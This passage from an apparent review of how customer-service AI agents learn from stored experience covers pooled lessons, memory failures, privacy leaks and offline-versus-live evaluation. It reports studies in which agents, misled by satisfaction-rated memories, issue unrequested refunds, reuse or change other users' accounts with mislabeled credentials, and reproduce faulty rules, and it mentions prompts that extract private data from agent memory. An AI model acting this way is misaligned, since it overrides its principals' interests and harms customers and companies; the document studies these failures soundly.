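Averaging over too broad a group hides exceptions. Suppose 95 percent of requests about damaged goods concern ordinary items, and 5 percent concern spare parts for machines that the customer needs to keep running. Customers who ordered spare parts mostly want a replacement rather than a refund. The table shows the share of cases each action resolves.

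| | Ordinary items | Spare parts | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a refund | 90% | 30% | 87% |
| Send a replacement | 70% | 90% | 71% |

A company that pools everything will offer refunds to everyone and resolve 87 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent under separate rules. The 3-point difference is easy to miss in an overall score, but pooling lowers the success rate for spare parts from 90 to 30 percent.

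Groups can also be too narrow. If the company divides 400 episodes by 20 product types, five payment methods and four stated reasons, it creates 400 groups with an average of one episode each. Lessons from these groups are then as prone to chance error as single-episode lessons, and many groups have no episode of the alternative action for comparison.

Statisticians often compromise through *partial pooling*, which lets a small group borrow evidence from a larger one. A simple version estimates the success rate of an action as

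$$\hat{p} = \frac{s + m\,p_{\text{wide}}}{n + m},$$

where $s$ is the number of successes in the narrow group's $n$ episodes, $p_{\text{wide}}$ is the rate in the wider group and $m$ sets how many episodes the wider rate counts for. Take $m = 10$, and suppose the company has one failed refund and one successful replacement for spare parts. The estimates are 79 percent for refunds and 74 percent for replacements, so it keeps offering refunds. With ten of each action, of which three refunds and nine replacements succeeded, the estimates are 58.5 and 80.5 percent, and spare parts get their own rule.

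Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, kept lessons about individual tasks and about types of task. On household tasks unlike those in training, removing the lessons about types lowered the success rate from 90.8 to 89.6 percent with one model and from 89.1 to 85.6 percent with another. The broader lessons therefore helped, although the first difference is small. The benchmark supplied the task types, but a company would have to define its own.

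Zhang and colleagues also scored each attempt on its length, invalid actions, repeated loops and how early the first error occurred, in addition to whether it succeeded. Such a score can separate two attempts that both succeeded, which reduces the ties that make small groups uninformative. When they scored only success or failure and switched off some other parts of the system, success on familiar household tasks fell from 91.4 to 78.8 percent with one model and from 88.1 to 76.9 percent with the other. In customer service, a score that favours short conversations could penalise an agent for checking a customer's identity.

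Any grouping must also use information that the agent has when it needs the lesson. An analyst reading finished transcripts can easily separate customers who needed a spare part from those who wanted a refund, but the agent sees only "my item arrived broken". It can't tell which lesson applies unless it asks or the order data show what the item is for.

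## Tests of how stored experience goes wrong

In the experiments above, stored lessons mostly helped, and the harmful ones were by-products. Other researchers have designed tests specifically to trace how a bad record or rule changes what an agent does next.

### A memory in which refunds always succeed

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote a service agent's memory by hand. The agent's instructions define a conversation as successful if the customer's satisfaction score is at least 90 out of 100. The memory lists how each action has done so far:

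| Action | Success rate | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 99.5% | 98 |
| Offer an alternative | 10% | 45 |
| Transfer to a person | 5% | 30 |
| Explain company policy | 2% | 15 |

The memory also holds three successful and three failed conversations. The agent gave a refund in every successful one, including one to a customer who had only asked about the return policy and was pleasantly surprised. In two of the failed conversations, the agent gave the customer unwelcome news, once that a discount code had expired and once that a second charge was a temporary hold that would take days to disappear.

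A new customer then asked what the exchange policy was. Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order in full and never answered the question. It justified the refund by citing the two success rates, 99.5 and 2 percent, and the earlier customer who had asked about returns.

This was one of ten service cases. A human judge and a language model each decided whether the agent's memory had led it to an inappropriate decision. The counts cover every kind of inappropriate decision, and Shao and colleagues don't report unneeded refunds separately.

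| Model | Inappropriate, human judge | Inappropriate, language model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With an empty memory, the count was zero for every model. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the judges assessed whether past interactions had misled the agent, which can hardly happen to an agent that has none. Newer models have since replaced all seven and may behave differently.

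The same models were often more careful in other settings. GPT-5 made no inappropriate decisions in ten sales cases and ten financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 told a customer with a gunshot wound to go to hospital, although its memory showed that such advice had received very low ratings. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training, which then overrides the memory. An unnecessary refund endangers nobody, so it would not trigger that training.

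Refunds look so good in this memory because the stored score measures customer satisfaction but not the refund's cost to the company. Suppose a satisfied customer is worth 10 euros in future business and the order cost 40 euros. The average return is then $0.995 \times 10 - 40 = -30.05$ euros for a refund and $0.02 \times 10 = 0.20$ euros for an explanation. Explaining leaves the company about 30 euros better off, even though its recorded success rate is about one-fiftieth that of a refund.

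The success rates also combine all kinds of requests, and both failed explanations went to customers with a complaint. Separate rates for neutral questions might still favour refunds as long as the score ignored their cost.

Shao and colleagues tried adding an instruction to treat the memories as reference only and decide independently. Across all four scenarios (service, sales, medicine and finance), the average rate of inappropriate decisions fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. A coding agent solved 60 percent of 50 software tasks with or without the instruction. Shao and colleagues did not test the more direct fix of including the refund's cost in the score.

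In a second experiment, the agent added to its memory as it worked. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customers and the agent for 100 rounds, and the agent stored its rating after each one. Its answers to ten test requests stayed acceptable until round 60, when they suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

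One lucky episode can therefore start a bad habit, at least in simulation. But it is unclear how the simulated customers scored refunds. The rating instructions in the paper's appendix describe a customer who rewards a salesperson for lying about a drone, which doesn't fit this scenario.

None of this gives a failure rate for a real service, which is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{misleading memory}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{misleading memory}).$$

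The constructed cases measure only how often the agent goes wrong when it draws on such a memory, which is about 90 percent of the time here. If one conversation in 200 drew on such a memory, the agent would go wrong in 0.45 percent of all conversations, and if one in five did, in 18 percent. A company would have to use its own records to find out how often its conversations draw on such a memory.

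### Mistakes that an agent copies from itself

The refund memory was misleading from the start. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent starts with 100 or 180 examples and keeps adding its own results. Their three agents all ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing code, one plans the path of a car, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. For each new task, the program adds one to four similar past tasks to the prompt, along with what the agent did in each.

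The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. The correlation doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. For better evidence, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its own outputs with correct ones. The agent did better immediately, and when it was storing everything, the gap widened as the run continued. In another test, they added random errors to the starting examples. Performance dropped within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new.

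They then compared four rules for what to store. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

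Storing everything cost the driving agent 8 points compared with storing nothing, and the health-records agent almost 4. The network agent hardly changed.

A small model of the feedback helps to explain why agents differ. Let $a$ be the agent's error rate when the retrieved example is correct, $b$ its error rate when the example is faulty, and $x$ the faulty share of the memory. If the agent stores everything, $x$ drifts towards the level at which new results are faulty as often as old ones:

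$$x = a(1-x) + bx, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{a}{1-(b-a)}.$$

With $a = 10$ percent and $b = 60$ percent, the error rate doubles to 20 percent and stays there. If the agent copies more faithfully, with $b = 95$ percent, the error rate settles at 67 percent. A check that rejects 90 percent of faulty results and no correct ones would keep the error rate near 11 percent in both cases.

Deleting stored examples can also help, but only if results are judged accurately. Xiong and colleagues removed examples that the agent had used at least five times with poor results. When they judged results against the known answers, this raised the health-records agent from 38.9 to 42.7 percent and the network agent from 63.3 to 67.7. When a language model was the judge, the same procedure lowered the network agent from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, because its mistakes caused useful examples to be deleted. Deleting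 rarely used examples was safer, shrinking the memory by 60 to 85 percent and never lowering scores by more than 1.5 points.

A company's situation is usually closer to the tests that used a language-model judge than to those that used known answers. Its logs contain ratings and transfers, which have the biases described earlier, but seldom a verified right answer. The agents in these tests also did not serve customers, so the size of the drops may differ in customer service.

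### Faulty rules that come back

Xiong and colleagues stored individual results. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) examine general rules drawn from such results and describe a loop they call *error reproduction*. An agent follows a faulty rule, the log records what the agent did, and a language model later reads the log and writes the rule again.

Suppose a customer-service agent has a stored rule to refund missing parcels without checking the tracking data, and a supervisor deletes it. The log still contains hundreds of conversations in which the agent refunded without a check and the customer left satisfied, so the rule returns when the company next extracts procedures from the log. Any other rules already derived from those conversations also remain in place.

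Wang and colleagues express the risk of one faulty rule leading to another being stored as the product of three probabilities, $q\alpha\eta$. Here $q$ is the probability that the records used to write a new rule include conversations held under a faulty one, $\alpha$ is the probability that the new rule is then faulty too, and $\eta$ is the probability that the system stores that faulty rule. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the risk is 18 percent for each new rule. Expert review that cut $\eta$ to 0.1 would reduce it to 2 percent.

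In their experiments, agents practised for ten rounds and were then tested on held-out tasks in three simulated settings: household chores, a web shop and school science experiments. On average across these settings and three models, agents succeeded in 53.5 percent of tasks when they stored whole episodes, 49.0 percent when they stored rules, and 49.3 percent when they stored both. The best design succeeded in 59.9 percent of tasks. It kept the episodes, wrote fresh guidance for a task when past results suggested this would help, and discarded the guidance afterwards.

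A narrower comparison changed only what happened to the guidance after use.

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored for later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, web shop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, web shop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Llama 4 Scout completed 29.3 percent of the chores with no memory, so storing the guidance erased all its gains from experience. The comparison doesn't show that faulty rules were producing more faulty rules, because a sound rule written for one task can also do harm when the agent retrieves it for another.

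The direct evidence for the loop is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if agents' success rate on held-out tasks was at least 5 points lower when they retrieved the rule than when they didn't. In most of six settings, rules written from episodes that had used a suspect rule were suspect more often than other rules, by up to 55 points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since agents fail at them whatever rules they retrieve. Wang and colleagues call the result an association and don't report how many rules were in each group.

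Another test measured the effect of deliberately wrong rules. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent succeeded in 23 percent without rules, 40 percent with useful rules and 20 percent with wrong ones. With wrong rules, it completed about one task fewer than with no rules and about six fewer than with useful ones. The test ended before anyone could write new rules from the results, so it measures the immediate harm of wrong rules but not their effect on later rules.

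Screening had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before storage, the score of an agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent in the web shop. Adding the approved rules to the agent that discards its guidance lowered its score from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

### One bad episode and one bad rule

Pooling episodes makes a lesson less likely to be wrong, but a wrong lesson then affects more conversations. Suppose customers make 300 requests a month about missing parcels. If 25 narrow lessons, each based on one episode of each action, cover 12 requests apiece, the 12 percent chance of a wrong ranking calculated earlier means that about 36 customers a month get the worse treatment. A single rule based on 50 episodes of each action has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so an average of 3 customers a month get the worse treatment. But if that rule is wrong, all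 300 do.

The 1 percent covers only chance error, so biased outcome labels can still produce a wrong rule. Each month then adds 300 conversations in which the agent followed the rule and the outcome was labeled "resolved". Anyone counting episodes will mistake these for independent evidence, even though the rule helped produce them.

Wang and colleagues record which rules were in the prompt during each episode. A company that did the same could re-examine a rule after excluding the episodes that had it in the prompt. Wang and colleagues don't claim that faulty rules always spread further than faulty episodes, since an agent can also copy a bad episode, as Xiong and colleagues found.

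Keeping the original episodes at least makes it possible to correct a rule. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents played 20 text games with hidden rules several times each. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, one method produced an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An agent that rereads the failed attempt can still see that only one combination was tried.

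Whether an agent does better with its complete earlier games or with short lessons written after each game depends on the model. With Kimi K3, the average score was 48.0 with complete games and 40.4 with lessons. With Claude Opus 5, the scores were 48.2 and 48.8, respectively.

### Customer details in stored conversations

A shared memory can also carry one customer's details into another customer's conversation. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this with no attacker present. Agents in AppWorld were given a memory of 763 past logins by all users. For 84.7 percent of the apps that the tasks required, the memory search returned somebody else's login details, but the agents rarely used them.

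One stress test removed the user's own details and labeled another person's details as the user's. Seven agents then used the wrong details in 80 to 94 percent of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43 percent. Those rates apply only when the right record is missing and the wrong one is mislabeled, and the test doesn't measure how often this happens in a company's own memory.

Naming the owner in each entry cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs, but each model completed three to five fewer tasks successfully when the memory was clean. Labels work less reliably for preferences. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents saw every user's preferences, labeled by user, and were told to put the current user's first. One customer's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent followed another customer who had ordered the drink hot. Outsiders can also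 try to extract private details. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) found that suitable prompts recover private requests from an agent's memory, and that how much they recover depends heavily on how developers set up the memory.

Pooled lessons should expose less personal information, because a procedure based on hundreds of customers doesn't need any one customer's address. They are also shorter than the original records. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) cites a case in which 33,000 tokens of records became 3,000 tokens of lessons, but warns that a written lesson may still quote private content. The MemOrb reflection that included a customer's 12-digit order number is an example. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) found that when developers distilled skills from one person's records, stricter removal of personal information reduced leakage but did not end it.

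A company could keep a detail only if it occurs in the pooled conversations of, say, ten different customers. That would drop order numbers and home addresses but keep the name of a courier that often loses parcels. None of these studies compares leakage from single-episode and pooled lessons, so the size of pooling's advantage is unknown.

Pooling conversations makes deletion harder. If a customer asks a company to erase a conversation, the company can find and remove the record. But Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, point out that summaries and skills derived from a record survive its deletion and need separate treatment. For a procedure drawn from 400 conversations, the company needs a list of all 400 and a way to rebuild the procedure from the other 399.

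## Studies that compare offline scores with live results

A company that chooses between agents by an offline score assumes that a higher score means better service. Testing this assumption requires measuring several changes to an agent, each both offline and with real customers. Learn-to-Ask's live test gave results for only one model. Few studies have the necessary data, and most of those use scores from a model that grades new replies rather than estimators that reweight old conversations.

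### Agreement on replies and agreement on changes

Teams usually check a judging model by comparing its verdicts on individual replies with human ones. But in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) argues that a team deciding what to deploy needs to know whether changes that raise the judge's score also raise the live result. A judge could grade correctness perfectly and still mislead the team if a change made replies more correct but so long that customers gave up.

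Past changes can show whether offline scores predict live results, but noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, the offline effects of changes explain 60 percent of the variation in their live effects. Sampling error in both measurements would reduce this to $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 24$ percent in the recorded results. A weak correlation in a company's records may therefore come from small tests rather than a bad score.

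Bias in the judge is more dangerous, because larger tests don't reduce it. Suppose a new version actually raises the share of good replies by 2 percentage points, but the judge recognises good replies 3 percentage points less often when the new version writes them. With the other values in Schultzberg's example, the measured effect is a loss of 0.25 percentage points.

Schultzberg also calculates when a team could skip the live test, using an invented company with 200 past changes. If the team accepts a 10 percent risk that a change lowers the true resolution rate, the offline score must rise by at least 2.94 points. Only 14 percent of changes meet that threshold and 6 percent score badly enough to drop, so the remaining 80 percent still need a live test. In real data on 183 changes to news headlines, a judge's rating of how informative the headline was explained about 2 percent of the variation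 in clicks. That judge was not designed to predict clicks, so the result shows the risk of using mismatched scores more than a problem with judges in general.

### Eleven versions of a banking agent

Gupta and colleagues compared offline scores with live results for Nubank's card-delivery agent. Three operations analysts labelled conversations on five criteria, such as whether the agent had collected a full address before sending a new card. They explained each label in writing, and the majority label counted as correct. Each criterion had between 90 and 888 labelled examples.

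An optimisation program then rewrote the judging model's instructions using the analysts' explanations. For the address criterion, the instructions grew from about 12 lines to 80 and added cases such as a customer who confirms the address on file. On the four criteria with published results, the judges matched the analysts on 73 to 89 percent of held-out examples. The 89 percent is 24 of 27 conversations, only three more than a judge would get right by always giving the more common answer.

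The judges graded real or simulated conversations, and each version's offline score was its average failure rate. Nubank dropped unpromising versions and launched the others. It measured live results with a recommendation score, the share of customers very likely to recommend the service minus the share unlikely to. Versions 8 and 10 had failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the original agent's and recommendation scores up to 37 points higher. Version 6 barely improved on either measure.

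Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in the text. Ten new versions are also too few to estimate it precisely. If the versions were independent and the observed correlation were 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 0.95.

The versions aren't independent, because they build on one another. The original agent could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff. Later versions added a written procedure, delivery tracking and the ability to order a replacement card. Each addition should improve both the judges' verdicts and customers' satisfaction, so the correlation may mostly reflect that an agent that can replace a card is better than one that can't. The comparison of TeleTune's four rule libraries has the same weakness. Version 6 is some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions were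 just better on every measure.

Nubank's switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 comes closer to an ordinary choice between candidates. The failure rate fell on every criterion except brevity, and the live results improved too. But this is only one pair of models, and the team also had to adapt the instructions to GPT-5.

Nubank can't know whether customers would have liked the versions that the judges rejected, because customers never used them. Schultzberg notes that using only changes that passed an earlier screen also biases the estimated relationship between offline scores and live results, unless the analysis corrects for the screen.

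The 37-point gain is good evidence that the new agent serves customers better than the old one. The share of customers who solved their problem without staff also rose, by 29 points, so the gain did not come from handing more hard cases to staff. But the gain would have been just as large if nobody had computed an offline score, so it is not evidence that offline scores predict live results.

Among Nubank's other agents, a larger offline gain didn't come with a larger live gain. For the debt agent, failures fell by 3.5 points while the recommendation score rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by about 15 and 11 points, and the recommendation score rose by 4.5. The criteria differ between agents, so a company would need a separate record of past changes for each task.

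### Forecasts fixed before the live experiment

A team that knows the live results can adjust its offline score, even unintentionally, until the two agree. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, prevented this at Meta by finalizing the forecasting formula and computing every offline prediction before the experiment exposed any users to the new version.

Their method has three steps:

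1. The candidate assistant replies to 4,832 fixed conversation histories.
2. A classifier estimates, for each reply, the chance that the user would come back within six hours. The difference between the candidate's average and the current assistant's is the raw score.
3. A formula fitted to earlier experiments turns the raw score and three other facts known in advance into a forecast of engagement over seven days. One of these facts is whether the candidate's model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

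The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Of these, 68 had a statistically significant live effect. A forecast counted as predicting an effect if its margin of error excluded zero.

| | Raw score | Frozen forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 72 | 75 |
| Same direction as a significant live effect | 24 | 58 |
| Opposite direction | 31 | 0 |
| Live result inconclusive | 17 | 17 |
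| Significant live effects without a call | 13 | 10 |

The forecast had an F1 score of 81.1 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for the raw score. F1 combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of live effects that were found.

Most of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different tiers, where 31 of the raw score's 32 predictions had the wrong direction and all 33 of the frozen forecast's predictions were right. Between models of the same tier, the forecast was right in 25 of 42 predictions, hardly better than the raw score's 23 of 40. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, also run after the formula was fixed, the forecast was right about all 22 comparisons between tiers, but none of its 12 predictions within a tier matched a significant live effect.

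In that earlier batch, a version of the formula that used only the model's tier, with the full forecast's margins of error, reached an F1 of 97.8 percent. Knowing which model was stronger therefore accounted for most of the formula's accuracy in that batch. The tier can't help a company choose between two prompts for the same model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own product decisions are largely of this kind.

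The 113 comparisons also contain less information than 113 independent ones would, because many share a control group and 36 come from one experiment. When each experiment counts equally, the F1 falls to 63.0 percent. The predictions preceded the outcomes, but Li and colleagues chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes.

Engagement is a poor measure of customer service. A user's return within six hours may be a good sign for an assistant, but a customer who contacts support twice in six hours probably still has a problem. Customer-service teams can still adopt the procedure of committing to forecasts in advance and counting the wrong ones. This procedure also revealed weak offline scores. On a set of 157 comparisons, the calibrated forecast reached an F1 of 72.4 percent, while the best of five other offline evaluators in use in the same programme reached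 46.7 percent and the worst scored zero.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a study of programming assistance, found less agreement between offline and live results. It compared five offline benchmarks with full live tests of 20 candidates. None of the correlations was significant after correction for the number tested. Higher scores on one benchmark were associated with more accepted suggestions but also more dismissed ones, possibly because high-scoring models made more suggestions. Most comparisons included only eight to ten candidates, so the study could easily have missed a moderately useful benchmark.

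### How customers' reactions can reverse a ranking

Offline and live tests can disagree even when both are large and free of error. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two writing assistants. Both produce a usable draft for 90 percent of routine emails. For difficult emails, the old assistant succeeds 30 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent. The new assistant also writes excellent drafts far more often, and a user who receives one brings a difficult email next.

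After the first request, 90 of each model's 100 users make a second. The old model receives 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, and the new model receives 10 routine and 80 difficult. The old model succeeds on 83.3 percent of these second requests and the new model on 72.2 percent, so the new model looks worse even though it is better.

The live difference has two parts. Let $q_0(x)$ and $q_1(x)$ be the shares of request type $x$ that the old and new agents receive, and $s_0(x)$ and $s_1(x)$ their success rates:

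$$\sum_x q_1 s_1 - \sum_x q_0 s_0 = \sum_x q_0\,(s_1 - s_0) + \sum_x (q_1 - q_0)\,s_1.$$

An offline test on old requests measures the $s_1-s_0$ part, which is a gain of 4.4 points here. The other part, the effect of the changed mix of requests, is a loss of 15.6 points. Together they give the live difference of −11.1 points.

Li shows that offline and live tests must rank the models the same way if the offline lead is large enough relative to the shift in requests and to how much the new model's success varies across requests. Support customers have less freedom in what they ask than users of a writing assistant, because they arrive with a particular problem. But someone who gets a quick answer about a parcel may go on to dispute a charge. Comparing success separately for each kind of request keeps such a change from looking like a decline in quality.

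### Simulated customers and real people

Developers usually test a candidate agent in whole conversations with simulated customers before launch. Jiang and colleagues, for example, score every version of Keeta's agent on the same 559 simulated cases. Two studies have replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent of conversations.

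The simulated customers were easier to serve. A person might write only that they needed help with a return, while a simulated customer often supplied a name, an email address, an order number and a date all at once. People also complained when something went wrong, whereas simulated customers tended to politely suggest another approach. The table gives the share of messages with each feature.

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
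|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and neither were four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour. In a trial on 50 tasks, describing the differences in the prompt made some features more human but lowered overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

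The benchmark's results also differed from the participants' judgments. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check, participants judged 70.6 percent successful. Of those that passed, they judged 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both measures can be wrong. Customers can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has changed the wrong order, while the automatic check has known faults and counts some acceptable solutions as failures.

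Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied 18 retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded in 30.8 percent of conversations on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0 percent on tasks it had solved in three of five runs.

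Chance may explain part of the result on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would probably have looked easier in a second round of simulation. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60 to 39 percent.

The choice of simulated customer also affects the agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. A company that changes the simulator between tests of two versions of its agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

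A single average also does not show differences between customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, respectively. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

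Participants in both studies were playing a role and had no money or order of their own at stake, so real customers may differ from simulated ones even more. Neither study shows whether simulated and real customers rank several agents in the same order, which matters most for choosing an agent. Inflated scores don't change the ranking if every agent's score rises by the same amount. An equal rise seems unlikely when one agent's main strength is asking good questions, because a simulated customer who volunteers everything gives it little chance to use that strength.

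Li, Nath and colleagues offer a little evidence that simulation can improve a forecast. When a simulated user continued each conversation for three turns, the F1 score rose from 68.2 to 81.9 percent on 130 comparisons, but it fell to 76.2 percent by eight turns. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7.

### What a live test costs

For a standard test with 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, each group needs roughly

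$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

ratings, where $p$ is the current share of satisfied customers and $\delta$ the change to detect. With 80 percent satisfied and a change of 2 points, this is $16 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.02^2 = 6{,}400$. If 5 percent of customers leave a rating, each group needs 128,000 conversations.

| Change from 80% satisfied | Ratings per group | Conversations per group |
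|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 256 | 5,120 |
| 5 points | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| 2 points | 6,400 | 128,000 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 512,000 |

A service with 10,000 conversations a day, split evenly, would need about 26 days to detect the 2-point change. Detecting the same change in an outcome that the log records for every conversation, such as a transfer to staff, would take only a twentieth as many conversations at the same base rate, but customers may care less about that outcome.

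Published tests vary widely in size. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a 14-day test of an assistant at Meituan with nearly two million users in each group. The test was large enough to establish a 0.89 percent relative rise in the number of effective queries, but it measured engagement and orders, not solved problems.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a much smaller test, with about 1,300 users in each group. Replays of old conversations had suggested that the new assistant would steer fewer users towards a human agent. The live test confirmed this, as replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56 to 2.49 percent. The share of users who solved their own problem rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −2 to 12, so it is unclear whether the new assistant helped more people. Actual transfers to staff stayed about the same.

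A larger test can still produce mixed results. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which tested more than 17,000 conversations per group, a trained support agent handled 80.8 percent of conversations without staff, compared with 63.3 percent for the bot it was meant to replace. Average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.45. An offline score that correctly predicted the rise in automation would have been wrong if used to predict satisfaction, so a company has to decide beforehand which live result its score should predict.

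### Steps between offline tests and a full live test

*Silent running*, also called shadow testing, gives the candidate the same incoming messages as the current agent, but the company never sends the candidate's replies. The company must block or simulate any tool that changes an account. Silent running can uncover crashes, slow replies, faulty tool requests and forbidden promises, and it covers products and rules too new to appear in the old logs. It can't show how customers would react and, like next-turn scoring, it misses compounding error.

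OpenAI tested a closely related method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Researchers cut recorded conversations after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply and counted each kind of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their estimates before looking at any usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

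In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were right 92 percent of the time about whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, compared with 54 percent for forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and smaller changes are harder to predict. The comparison also doesn't measure whether users got what they needed.

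The candidate agent can also draft replies for staff to send, edit or reject, as engineers do with the agent's drafts at Alibaba Cloud. Each correction is an expert's label on a current case, and customers respond to the drafts that staff send. The results still reflect the combined work of the agent and staff, because staff remove the worst replies. Hurried staff may also approve drafts they wouldn't have written themselves, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the agent is ready to work unsupervised.

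Customers first deal with the candidate directly when it serves a small share of traffic. Nubank tracks satisfaction, self-service, transfers and errors at this stage. For a company with 10,000 conversations a day, a 1 percent share is 100 conversations a day. At that rate, the company would need 30 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing a serious mistake that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. Detecting a 2-point change in satisfaction would take about 640 days, even with all the remaining traffic as the control group. The 1 percent stage can therefore reveal frequent or dramatic failures, but the company has to raise the share before it can measure an ordinary improvement.

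A company whose offline scores have predicted live results well may want to skip live tests for high-scoring changes. It would then stop collecting the results it needs to detect when the scores are no longer predictive. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of those changes to a live test anyway.

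## Reports from services in operation

Companies publish some results from AI agents and assistants already in use with real customers. These reports show things that no benchmark can, such as how staff react to an assistant, what an agent costs to run and which failures occur in ordinary traffic. They are weaker evidence of what caused a gain, because a company usually changes several things at once and often keeps its absolute figures private. The comparison group therefore matters more than the size of the gain. Companies also have little reason to write about projects they abandoned, so published successes don't show how often such projects succeed.

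### Keeta's first model

Keeta's service agent handles missing items, cold food, late deliveries, refunds and cancellations in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. It ran on GPT-5.4, a commercial model. Jiang and colleagues set out to replace GPT-5.4 with an in-house model that would be cheaper, faster and easier to control. They started from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an openly available model with 31 billion weights, and called their method CARE.

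The first training set came from conversations that the GPT-5.4 agent had held. Preparing it took three steps:

1. **Screening.** Automatic checks removed conversations with garbled language, broken sequences of actions or too much text. A language model then read each remaining conversation with its tool results and looked for faulty decisions, such as saying it had contacted the courier when the log showed no such action. A low rating alone was not enough to reject a conversation. If the evidence was inconclusive, the conversation stayed out.
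2. **Balancing.** In an early sample, one kind of problem made up 37.8 percent of conversations. The program therefore divided the training set as evenly as the supply allowed, first among groups of regions, then among kinds of problem, then among single regions.
3. **Rewording.** A model rewrote some of the agent's sentences in the tone of human staff. The program rejected any rewrite that changed an action, a tool call or the order of messages.

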